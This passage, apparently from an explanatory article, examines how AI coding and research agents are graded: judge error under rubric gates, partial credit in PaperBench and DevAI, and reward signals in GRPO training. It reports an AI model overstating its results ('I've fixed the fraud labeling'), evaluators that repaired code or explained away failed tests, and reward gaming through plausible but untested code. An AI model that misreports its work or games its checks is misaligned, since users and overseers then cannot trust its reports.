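| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

A single combined score would hide the fact that GPT-5.5 is first by a wide margin on one measure and last on the other. Someone who wants a quick prototype might reasonably choose GPT-5.5, while a team that has to maintain the code would prefer Fable 5.

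### How judge errors build up under a gate

Suppose an attempt truly meets all six rubric items, and the judge recognizes each met item with probability 0.86, independently of the others. If the rubric score is an average, it will come out at 0.86 on average. In the 0.7/0.3 sum, the attempt then loses only about 0.04. But if all six items are mandatory, the attempt passes only when the judge gets every one of them right:

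$$0.86^6 \approx 0.40$$

A perfect attempt would pass a gate of six mandatory items about 40% of the time, compared with 74% for two items and 22% for ten. For it to pass the six-item gate 90% of the time, the judge would have to recognize each met item about 98.3% of the time.

Strict gates like this one produce many false fails but few false passes. Suppose the judge also wrongly accepts an unmet item 14% of the time. An attempt that misses one of the six items then passes only about 7% of the time, because the judge has to wrongly accept that item and correctly accept the other five.

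The 0.86 in this calculation measures something different from the 85–86% agreement between model judges and an engineer in the sudo L7 study. Agreement covers both met and unmet items, but a perfect attempt can fail only if a judge marks a met item as unmet.

Suppose attempts meet 80 of 100 rubric items, and two judges each agree with the engineer on 86. The lenient judge correctly marks 76 of the 80 met items and 10 of the 20 unmet ones, while the strict judge correctly marks 66 of the met items and all 20 unmet ones. If each judge's errors were independent, a perfect attempt would pass a gate requiring all six of its items 74% of the time with the lenient judge and 32% of the time with the strict one. The engineer can also be wrong, so a disagreement may not be the judge's error.

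Real errors also cluster, because a judge that misreads one function may give wrong verdicts on every item about it. This probably explains why one of the four Django patches that made the same change scored far lower than the others. Clustering lets more perfect attempts pass a gate, because the errors fall on fewer attempts. If all the judge's errors on an attempt always came together, a perfect attempt would pass 86% of the time instead of 40%. The true figure for a judge like this is probably between the two.

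Different judges also tend to get the same items wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 questions that one specialized judge model had confidently got wrong and gave them to three language models. They repeated the wrong verdict 218 times out of 252, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. A vote among several judges therefore corrects fewer errors than it would if the judges made their mistakes independently.

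Removing every item on which judges disagree does not solve the problem. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gives the probability that an item survives if $K$ judges must agree with one another on all $M$ pieces of work:

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is each judge's error rate, and the formula assumes independent errors. With three judges, an error rate of 0.14 and six attempts, the rule would keep only about 7% of items. It removes useful items as readily as useless ones. The proposed alternative is a vote that gives more weight to judges with better records.

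### Giving the test output to the judge

A grader can also keep test results out of the formula altogether. The judge receives the test output as evidence, along with the code and the trajectory, and uses it to decide each rubric item:

$$v_i = J(\text{item } i,\ \text{attempt},\ \text{test output}), \qquad P = \prod_{i \in M} v_i$$

$J$ stands for the judge's verdict. Under this rule, B's nine passes out of ten do not determine its grade. The judge can mark the feature as working if the failed test requires an arbitrary function name, but should mark the relevant item as unmet if the failure shows that data was lost. The rule assumes that the judge can distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

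Surge AI's benchmark sudo L7, published by Heiner and colleagues in November 2026, works this way. Its 60 tasks imitate the vague requests that senior engineers get, such as "Make this faster". Thirty-eight come from private production codebases, and 10 rest on a false premise that the agent should point out. The right response may be a review or explanation instead of code.

For 44 of the tasks, the grader runs automatic checks after each attempt. These are usually the project's own tests, and the grader flags failures that existed before the agent started. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads this output, inspects the trajectory and can run the code itself. It marks each rubric item as pass, partial or fail.

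The task authors also rated how serious it would be to miss each of the 1,287 items:

| Severity | Meaning | Items | Can fail an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The main point of the task | 69 | Yes |
| Critical | The work fails without it | 305 | Yes |
| Major | The work may fail without it | 632 | No |
| Minor | Rarely decisive | 191 | No |
| Extra credit | Goes beyond the request | 90 | No |

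An attempt passes only if the judge gives a full pass to every crux and critical item. The judge never sees these severity labels, so they cannot make it more lenient on items that decide the whole grade. The benchmark applies the labels afterward, so anyone with the stored verdicts can try another scoring rule without rerunning the judge. Surge AI also calculates a continuous reward that gives credit for partial progress, but its leaderboard uses only the pass rate.

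Of the 374 gating items (crux and critical combined), 203 (54%) do not concern functional correctness. Many of these cover whether the agent checked its work or warned the user of a risk. An attempt can fail on honest reporting in 48 of the 60 tasks, the same number as on functional correctness.

In one task, the user of a charity app asks for a way to split a donation among several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and new database structures, and all 267 of its tests passed, along with four browser tests. The app could already split donations, so the project now has two ways to do it, even though the agent had come across the existing code while working. A test that only checked whether a user could split a donation might well pass on the original app, so it would not distinguish good work from needless work. The rubric checks whether the agent pointed to the existing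 feature.

In the other case, which is more debatable, a user asks the agent to make the fraud labels in some training data trustworthy. Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but its report began "I've fixed the fraud labeling" despite remaining problems it had identified. Sonnet repaired the one real bug it had found, added checks to expose other problems and explained what it could not fix without the actual data. Opus failed because of its opening claim, a serious fault since a user who trusted it might train a fraud detector on bad labels. But a user who read the whole report and wanted as many repairs as possible might prefer Opus's work. A weighted sum could give credit for the extra repairs, which don't count under the pass rule.

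These were the results on November 13, 2026, with three attempts at each task:

| Attempts passed | Model |
|---|---|
| 52.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 50.6% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 46.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 33.9% | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 32.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 31.1% | GPT-6 Astra |
| 9.4–18.9% | The other 13 models |

A model's three attempts at a task are not fully independent, because the task is equally hard each time, so Heiner and colleagues give a range for the margin of error. At a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin is 7.3 points if all of a model's attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard for it, and 12.7 points if its three attempts at each task always have the same result. Chance could explain the order of the top three models, but not their lead over the bottom 13.

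According to Cognition, GPT-6 Astra scored within three points of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0. On sudo L7, it scored 15 points lower than Opus 5.5. The tasks differ, and the sudo L7 gap could be due to chance under the wider margin. FrontierCode's criteria also mostly concern the patch, while the sudo L7 judge grades how the agent worked and what it told the user as well. A model that writes good code but reports on it carelessly would do worse on sudo L7.

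The results also provide a rough check on the calculation of judge error. Tasks average 6.2 gating items. If the judge recognized each met item with probability 0.86 and its errors were independent, even a perfect agent would pass only about 40% of the time, unless the gating items were spread very unevenly across tasks. Fable 5.2, which is surely not perfect, passes 52.2%. The judge must therefore recognize met gating items more than 86% of the time, or its errors must cluster.

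### A faulty test or an unrepeatable verdict

Giving the test output to a judge protects attempts from bad tests, such as the Django test that accepts only `0-0-0`. A judge could also recognize a test run that crashed because the machine ran out of memory. The protection matters most on open-ended tasks, where a fixed test suite is most likely to reject a good design.

When a judge decides the final verdict, it no longer follows from a fixed rule. Anyone who disagrees with a test result can rerun the test and find the line that failed, but a judge might excuse a failed test one day and not the next. Replacing the judge with a newer model can also change old scores. In sudo L7, the judge grades each attempt only once, and Heiner and colleagues do not report how often a second grading would turn a pass into a fail.

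The loss may be small when the judge stays the same. In the consistency check by Raghavendra and colleagues, one judge gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of items. If the unstable verdicts were spread at random, about 95% of six-item gates would contain none. However, that judge was grading written answers to questions about code and did not have to decide whether to believe a failed test.

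A repeatable verdict can also be wrong every time. A faulty test rejects the same correct patch on every run, while a judge that errs at random might accept it on some runs. Averaging over many tasks in a benchmark reduces the effect of random errors but not of consistent ones. For a single decision, such as whether to merge one patch, a random error is as harmful as a consistent one because there is no average to reduce its effect.

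Designers can divide the tests between the two methods. In the single-turn tasks of *Bank-World*, some executable checks are tied to particular rubric items. If such a check fails, its item fails too, whatever the judge concluded:

$$v_i = c_i \times J_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, and $J_i$ is the judge's own verdict. A software benchmark could use audited tests this way and give the judge the others as evidence. The collision check in the metal-cutting task should override the judge's verdict, but a test that requires a particular function name should not, at least until someone has confirmed that the request mentions the name.

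## How can an unfinished project earn partial credit?

Most attempts at long tasks leave something unfinished, so requiring every test to pass gives nearly all of them a zero. To tell them apart, a grader has to give credit for the parts that exist. The simplest way is to score each attempt by the share of tests it passes.

Suppose an agent builds a program that reads bank statements and works out a household budget, and the grader runs 100 tests. In one attempt, the agent writes every feature correctly but misspells the name of a file that all the others import. Python stops with an error before any test starts, so the attempt passes 0 of 100. Another attempt leaves out the budget calculation but passes 90 tests, because only 10 cover the calculation and the rest check things such as date formats and help messages. A developer could repair the first program in a minute, but would have to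 write the main part of the second.

Easy tests can far outnumber the important ones. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents change several codebases together, reports separate results for tests that already passed before the agent started and tests for the requested change. A Gemini model passed 97.18% of the first kind but only 8.67% of the second. One comparison in the paper covers 89 tasks with 18,051 tests of the first kind and 2,532 of the second. With that mix, the Gemini model would pass about 86% of all tests, while an agent that changed nothing would pass about 88%.

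*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) corrects for tests that need no work. The researchers first run the tests on an empty project, which passes $f$ of them, and on the original program, which passes $c$. An agent's program that passes $p$ tests then scores

$$s = \frac{p - f}{c - f}$$

with any negative result raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. If the empty project passes 30 tests, the original 90 and the agent's program 60, the score is 0.50. This removes the free points, but the program with the misspelled import would still score 0. A feature with forty tests would also still count forty times as much as a feature with one.

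A project can also have a high pass rate while missing features. In *Everything but the Software* (2026), agents extended software over ten cycles, and average pass rates on hidden tests stayed above roughly 88%. In one set-up, 16 of a GPT model's 21 projects still had incomplete required features when they reached a later extension task, yet the model succeeded at the extension in 14 of them. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) warns that pass rates on individual cases may hide failures of the whole codebase, and adds checks of its structure and design.

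### Breaking a research paper into small requirements

PaperBench gives partial credit through a rubric. An agent receives a machine learning paper and has to write all the code to reproduce its experiments, without using the original code. The benchmark has 20 papers from a 2024 conference. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks per paper writing the rubric with one of the paper's authors.

The rubric is a tree. At the top is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Below it are separate requirements for each contribution, and below those are smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements are called leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them. Each leaf belongs to one of three types:

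- **Code development:** the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the method.
- **Execution:** a particular step, such as training a model on a given dataset, has actually run.
- **Result match:** the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

Result leaves alone would be enough to define a full replication. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that an agent could earn partial credit for work that falls short of one.

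The agent must also submit a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all its experiments. After the attempt ends, the grader copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs the script there for up to 12 hours. The judge then reads the source code to grade code leaves, and both the source code and the log of the run to grade execution leaves. For result leaves, it reads the log and the files that the run created or changed, so old output files left by the agent don't count. A submission without the script scores 0 on every execution and result leaf but can still earn credit for code.

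The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Suppose one contribution is a new training method, with these three leaves:

| Leaf | Type | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements the method correctly | Code development | 1 | 1 |
| The script trains a model on all three datasets | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| The new method beats the old one on each dataset | Result match | 2 | 0 |

The agent's code is right, but the script crashes on the second dataset. The contribution's score is the weighted average of its leaves:

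$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 + 2 \times 0}{1 + 1 + 2} = 0.25$$

The same calculation repeats at each level up to the top. If this contribution has a weight of 3 and the only other contribution has a weight of 1 and a perfect score, the submission scores $(3 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 1)/4$, or about 0.44.

Unlike counting tests, the tree prevents a long list of easy checks from outweighing an important one, because a contribution with a hundred leaves still counts no more than its own weight. But the submission in this example scores 0.44 without ever showing the new method working.

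Real scores had the same weakness. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. That figure is now history. In April 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, reported 29.45% for GPT-5.5 and 33.73% for their own system of several agents, using a newer judge. The breakdown by leaf type in the original study is more informative than the averages:

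| Who attempted the papers | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, prompted to keep working | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best of three machine learning PhDs (three papers only) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Almost all the models' credit came from code that nobody had seen run successfully. Their scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few reached the main experiments.

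Starace and colleagues tested the judge against human grades for every leaf in partial replications of five papers. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. It scored highest on result leaves (0.94), followed by execution leaves (0.82), and lowest on code leaves (0.72), which produced nearly all of the agents' points.

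A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the run and grades only the code leaves. It cuts the cost of grading one submission from about $66 to $10. For o1, its scores correlated at only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark. Several later papers use the cheaper version, including *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025). *DeepCode* (2025) also reports a "Replication Score" based on code leaves alone. A high score on these leaves means that the code looks right to a model, which is a much weaker claim than the name suggests.

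### Requirements that depend on one another

The order of the requirements in a PaperBench rubric gives some indication of which ones depend on others, but the rubric does not specify the exact dependencies. An agent could in principle earn credit for a later step after failing the one it depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest recording the dependencies in future rubrics, as the earlier benchmark DevAI did.

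*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced DevAI, a set of 55 tasks that ask for small AI programs, and an agentic judge to grade attempts at them. The tasks have 365 requirements in total. In one task, a user wants a script that follows a blog post to hide text inside images. The first requirement is the script itself. The second, that the script saves images at 1080p, depends on the first. The third, a set of images that hide the word "FUTURE", depends on the second.

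When dependencies count, a requirement earns credit only if the agent has also met everything it relies on:

$$c_i = v_i \prod_{j \in D_i} v_j$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the agent met requirement $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $D_i$ is the set of its prerequisites, including indirect ones. Suppose an agent never gets the script working but makes suitable images in some other way. It earns credit for two of the three requirements if each is scored separately, but for none if prerequisites must also be met. The prerequisite rule prevents an agent from earning points for the expected output without the program that should produce it.

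Three human experts graded three agents, all running GPT-4o, and debated their verdicts until they agreed:

| Agent | Requirements met | Met along with all prerequisites | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 6.6% | 0 of 55 |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 29.0% | 1 of 55 |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 28.7% | 1 of 55 |

These agents are long out of date, but the gap between the first two columns shows how much partial credit can come from requirements whose prerequisites were not met. MetaGPT lost about 70% of its credit when the scoring took dependencies into account.

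The rule works only if the dependencies are real. If the script works and hides the right word but saves the images at 720p, the third requirement earns nothing, although the user might be happy with the images. Judging errors also build up along a chain, as they do under a gate, because wrongly failing one requirement can remove the credit for every requirement that depends on it.

An accurate judge therefore matters even more here than in an ordinary rubric. Zhuge and colleagues compared a plain model judge with an agentic one that maps the codebase, then finds and reads the files relevant to each requirement. On OpenHands' work, the agentic judge agreed with the experts' final verdicts on 90.4% of requirements, compared with 60.4% for the plain judge. The experts' first verdicts matched the final ones 85.7% of the time on average. On MetaGPT's work, the two judges were much closer, at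 88.5% and 84.2%, because most requirements were unmet and a judge that usually marks requirements as unmet will often be right.

Giving the agentic judge a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one wrong verdict led to others. Grading took about two hours and cost $31, while the experts took 86.5 hours. *AJ-Bench* (2026) later found that agentic judges also beat plain ones on tasks involving search, data and graphical interfaces.

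### An evaluator that writes its own checklist

People wrote the requirements for PaperBench and DevAI. *The Verification Horizon* instead uses an agentic judge that writes its own checklist from a project's specification. The judge then examines the final code over several rounds, writing and running tests. It reports the share of checklist items that passed and a separate overall score, which can reflect that some items matter more than others.

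Early versions of the evaluator gave scores that were too high. They often read the code without running it. When they did run tests, the tests covered single functions, so a project that would not start because of a broken import could still score well. They also sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests. Grading by the share of tests passed scores such projects too low, because a project that cannot start gets no credit however good the rest of it is.

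The Qwen Team changed the instructions to address each fault and checked the results on *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which has 104 tasks. In each task, an agent builds a whole Python library from a written description, and the library's original tests grade the result. The team collected up to four attempts per task and measured how often the evaluator's top choice was the attempt that passed the most tests. A random choice among four would be right about a quarter of the time, ignoring ties.

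With a Qwen model as the evaluator, this figure rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions of the instructions. A fifth version, with long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures, lowered it to 59.6%. In a separate comparison of models using the fourth version, Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 70.4%. The attempts it chose had an average test pass rate 5.2 percentage points below that of the best available attempts.

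The overall score correlated with the test results more strongly than the checklist did for all four models in the later comparison, but the checklist correlated more strongly for three of the five versions of the instructions. These figures only partly support the team's statement that the overall score follows the test results much more closely.

All these results also use the share of original tests passed as the correct score, so an evaluator that gave generous credit to the budget program with the misspelled import would count as wrong.

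The team then used the evaluator to choose training data. A stronger model had produced 19,050 usable attempts at building projects, and the evaluator gave 9,294 of them a score of at least 8, its mark for passing quality. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, to imitate different selections and tested it with network access disabled:

| Training data | Number of attempts | Final score |
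|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All usable attempts | 19,050 | 24.75 |

At equal size, the evaluator's selection did better by 1.91 points. This is weak evidence, because scores also varied a lot during training. The model trained on all the attempts scored 23.14, 21.15 and then 24.75 at successive checkpoints. Using all the attempts gave the best result but required more training. Selection may be most useful when the developer can train on only part of the data.

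### Should code that doesn't run earn anything?

Benchmark designers disagree about whether unfinished work should earn partial credit. In the three-leaf example, the agent wrote correct code but its script crashed on the second dataset, and PaperBench would give it 0.25. *Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build programs from a product description, gives credit only if the program passes all the hidden tests, so a similar crash would probably earn 0.

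*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 93 tasks in which agents reproduce experiments from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The grader deletes all the output, reruns the submission on a clean system and gives credit only for what the rerun produces. If a file is missing, the agent loses credit only on the rubric items that depend on it. If the script crashes on the second dataset, the results from the first can still count, but code that never ran cannot.

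The argument for giving credit to code that doesn't run is that the remaining fault may be tiny. Partial credit also lets graders measure improvement before any agent can finish a task. Graders still need to limit what counts as progress. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) scores successive versions of an agent's code from 0 to 100, and its instructions to rubric writers rule out credit for plans, explanations or exploring the codebase.

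The argument against grading code by reading it is that reading cannot establish whether the code works. Starace and colleagues accept this, which is why PaperBench has execution and result leaves. A crash may come from a typing error or from a design that could never work, and a judge that only reads the code may not be able to tell which. A more direct measure would be the time a developer needs to finish the job, which METR estimated for patches that had passed their tests. Estimating this time requires people, though, and would be expensive on large projects.

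An attempt can also run successfully without fully reproducing the paper. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both building the scientific model and executing it, but only 53 of them exceeded 90% overall, the threshold for a full reproduction. Many of the others ran without trouble but did not produce evidence for the paper's claim. *PRBench* (2026), which covers physics papers, reports a best overall score of 34%, yet no agent completed any task from start to finish.

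For measurement, a benchmark can settle much of the dispute by reporting both the average partial score and the number of tasks fully completed. GPT-6 Astra led PAPERBENCHX with an average partial score of 59.1%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's reproduction needs the number of full reproductions, but partial scores are better for comparing agents that rarely finish. For example, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 each fully reproduced seven papers, while their partial scores ranged from 40.8% to 52.5%.

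A developer training an agent must choose a single reward. If code earns credit without running, the agent may learn to write a lot of plausible code and neglect debugging. If nothing earns credit until the whole project works, the reward may be too sparse to learn from. The Qwen Team points out that an evaluator that correctly finds fault with every attempt can still stall reinforcement learning, because the scores hardly differ. The evaluator needs to rank attempts correctly and spread out their scores.

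In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce single figures from papers within an hour, and unfinished attempts could earn partial credit. If the agent exceeded a length limit or hit certain technical errors, the judge graded what existed like any other attempt. The judge had ten minutes, the same computing resources as the agent and permission to rerun the code, so it could check whether the code ran. It scored five aspects of the work between 0 and 1, including whether the experiment tested what the paper described, and the average became the reward. Code that didn't run could still earn some credit.

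Adjusting the weights is another compromise. If the three leaves in the earlier example had weights of 1, 4 and 5, correct code that never ran would earn 0.10 instead of 0.25. Completing the run would raise the score to 0.50, so the agent would gain four times as much from getting its code to run as from writing it.

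## Do rubric items help when almost every attempt fails the tests?

Rubric items can help because a judge can use them to tell failed attempts apart when the tests give all of them zero. One attempt may have found the cause of a bug and repaired half of it, while another never opened the right file. Whether rubric credit helps the agent learn to solve more tasks depends on how developers combine it with the test result and how well the judge ranks failed attempts. The evidence is limited, partly because training runs often leave out the hardest tasks.

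### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. The result is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts groups with large and small reward differences on the same scale.

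If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, $\sigma$ is about 0.33, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38. The model still learns nothing from a group in which all eight fail, or from one in which all eight pass. (Training software usually adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

The table gives the share of eight-attempt groups with each result, assuming that the attempts are independent.

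| Chance that one attempt passes | No passes | One pass | Two to seven passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 27.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 33.6% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.1% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 66.3% |

At a 5% success rate, about two-thirds of the groups contain no success. Larger groups would help, but a group needs 45 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. On tasks as long as those in SWE-Marathon, 45 attempts would use about 1.2 billion tokens.

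Developers can also choose which attempts to train on. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research-led framework for training agents, makes up to 16 attempts at a task and looks for a group of eight in which three to five passed. If no such group exists, it uses a less balanced one. A task with a 25% success rate would produce at least three passes in 16 attempts about 80% of the time, but one with a 5% success rate would do so only about 4% of the time. Selecting attempts this way therefore helps with moderately hard tasks, but much less with those that almost every attempt fails.

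### Behind a test gate, the rubric seldom matters on hard tasks

If passing the tests is a gate, an attempt earns its rubric score $R$ when every test passes and 0 otherwise. When all eight attempts fail, all eight rewards are still 0. The judge may have found large differences between the attempts, but those differences don't affect training.

The rubric does have an effect when more than one attempt passes. Suppose two of eight pass, with rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.3. With tests alone, both would get an advantage of 1.73. With the gated rubric, the attempt scoring 0.9 gets 2.5 and the one scoring 0.3 gets 0.5, while each failed attempt gets −0.5. Training then favors the cleaner solution over the poor one, and still favors the poor one over a failed attempt.

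If only one attempt in a group of eight passes, its rubric score doesn't affect its advantage unless the score is exactly 0. If the passing attempt's reward is $R$, the group mean is $R/8$ and the standard deviation is about $0.33R$, so the advantage is 2.65 whether $R$ is 0.9 or 0.3. Under this rule, the rubric can change the relative credit only in groups with at least two passes, which make up about 6% of groups at a 5% success rate.

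A gated rubric is far more useful on easy tasks. At a 95% success rate, all eight attempts pass in two-thirds of the groups, so the tests alone provide no training signal in those groups, but rubric scores can still separate clean patches from messy ones. The gate is therefore a good way to improve the quality of work an agent can already do, but it does little when almost every attempt fails.

### Added rubric credit can lose its weight

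The alternative is to add rubric credit to the test result, so that failed attempts can earn something too:

$$r_i = T_i + \lambda R_i$$

$T_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the rubric. A developer who doubts the judge might set $\lambda$ to 0.1, expecting the judge to have only a small influence. In a group where every attempt fails, however, $T_i$ is always 0 and the weight cancels:

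$$A_i = \frac{\lambda R_i - \lambda \bar{R}}{\lambda \sigma_R} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rubric scores. A weight of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1 or 0.001, apart from the tiny constant in the denominator.

Suppose eight attempts all fail, and the judge gives seven of them 0.50 and the last one 0.52. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rewards differ by only 0.002. After division by the group's standard deviation, the last attempt still gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as when one attempt solves the task and seven do not.

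A gap of 0.02 may mean nothing. When Gerek and colleagues had a judge grade the same patch repeatedly with the same rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. If the real quality of the attempts has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and the judge's random error has one of $\sigma_e$, the share of the variation that comes from error is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the error in rubric scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores when real quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, but half when that is also 0.02. If the attempts are equally bad, all of the variance is error. Groups of attempts with little or no difference in quality may be common on hard tasks, where most attempts go wrong early and in similar ways.

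Random errors in a judge's scores mostly slow training down, because they partly cancel over thousands of groups. But a consistent preference, such as one for confident comments, keeps pushing training in the same direction.

The weight works as intended when the tests separate the attempts. If one attempt passes, the test scores have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a rubric difference of 0.002 is negligible. A small $\lambda$ therefore limits the judge's influence in groups where the tests already provide a signal, but not where the judge provides the only signal, which is the case for most groups at a 5% success rate.

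Developers can preserve the weight's effect by subtracting the mean without dividing by $\sigma$. In the example, the attempt with 0.52 would then get an advantage of 0.00175, compared with 0.875 for a lone passing attempt. But the rubric would then have little influence even when its scores are right. Developers can also skip groups whose scores differ by no more than the judge's known error. Either way, they have to measure how reliably the judge ranks failed attempts before deciding how much those rankings should count.

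### What happened when developers added a learned score

The clearest experiment on added credit used a learned score instead of a rubric. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a language model that scores attempts. The model is given an attempt's full trajectory and patch, with a yes-or-no question about whether the attempt solved the task. The score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to "yes". The researchers trained it on about 100,000 trajectories, using test results as the correct answers.

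They then used this score $s$ in reinforcement learning:

$$r = s + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attempt resolves the issue} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is unfinished} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Successful attempts earn at least 1 and failed attempts at most 1, so the reward model can rank successes against each other and failures against each other, but cannot rank a failure above a success. Training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards of 16 attempts, so the earlier derivation applies. If all 16 finish and fail, the reward model alone determines the advantages.

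An agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. Its performance also rose faster and more smoothly. With the reward model alone, the agent improved faster than with tests at first but less in later stages, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the model's scores. They also ran a version with a poorly calibrated reward model. A reward model is well calibrated when its scores match how often attempts succeed, so that about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct.

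The table shows the results on four other benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

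This comparison varies the reward while keeping the training setup the same, so it comes close to isolating the effect of adding a learned score to the tests. The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, and chance could explain a good part of it. The combined reward also came first on all four other benchmarks, which makes a real benefit more likely. But the experiment does not show where the benefit came from, because the score distinguishes among successful attempts as well as among failed ones, and either could have helped.

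### A denser reward is not always a better one

The poorly calibrated model also gave fine-grained scores, so its reward was far denser than a pass or fail. Agents trained with it still did 8 to 15 points worse than agents trained with tests alone, which suggests that a denser reward is not enough to improve results.

The problem would have been easy to miss before training, because the poor model was about as good as a better one at choosing the best of several attempts, a common test for reward models. In another comparison, Shum and colleagues trained two reward models that improved this selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%. Reinforcement learning with one led to steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

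Choosing the best attempt requires only that a good one get the top score, but training uses the scores of all the attempts, so mistakes lower in the ranking matter too. The more useful of the two models was better at scoring successful attempts above failed ones, with an AUC (AUROC in Gerek and colleagues' terms) 0.095 higher. It was also about three times better calibrated. The two models were trained on different mixtures of data and differed on both measures, so the experiment cannot show whether ranking or calibration mattered more.

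Ranking may matter more than calibration under GRPO. If a judge scores every attempt at a task 0.2 too high, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. Squeezing all the scores into a narrower range has no effect either, because $\sigma$ shrinks with them. Shum and colleagues argue mathematically for calibration using a simpler training method that doesn't normalize the scores this way. They suggest that their argument extends to GRPO, but some of the errors it covers would cancel under GRPO.

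The ranking measure, AUC, also pools attempts at different tasks, while GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. A reward model could therefore score well partly by recognizing which tasks are easy. Even the finished SWE-RM had an AUC of only about 0.77 to 0.78 on attempts by two Qwen coding models, which means it ranked the failing attempt above the passing one in more than a fifth of pairs.

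An AUC based on test results measures whether successes score above failures. It does not measure whether the failures are ranked correctly, which matters when rewards are sparse. SWE-RM's training labels were only "solved" and "not solved", so it was not trained on examples of which of two failed attempts came closer. When every attempt in a group fails, it gives the highest score to the one that most resembles a success, which may be the closest to a solution or may only look the most finished.

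Records of longer tasks may not fit in a reward model's context window. In the study, a version of the reward model with a 32,000-token window could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, because the rest were too long. With a 128,000-token window, it could score 99.5%. These were attempts at ordinary bug fixes, and a project that takes days can produce a much longer record. A judge that is given only a summary may miss the step where an attempt went wrong.

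### Orchard's rubric for the way an agent works

*Orchard* uses a rubric in training, but most of it covers how carefully the agent checks its work. A model judge reads the whole trajectory and the final patch, then scores seven dimensions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The total is a weighted average of these scores.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | A small patch that repairs the cause, in files the agent has read | 0.15 |
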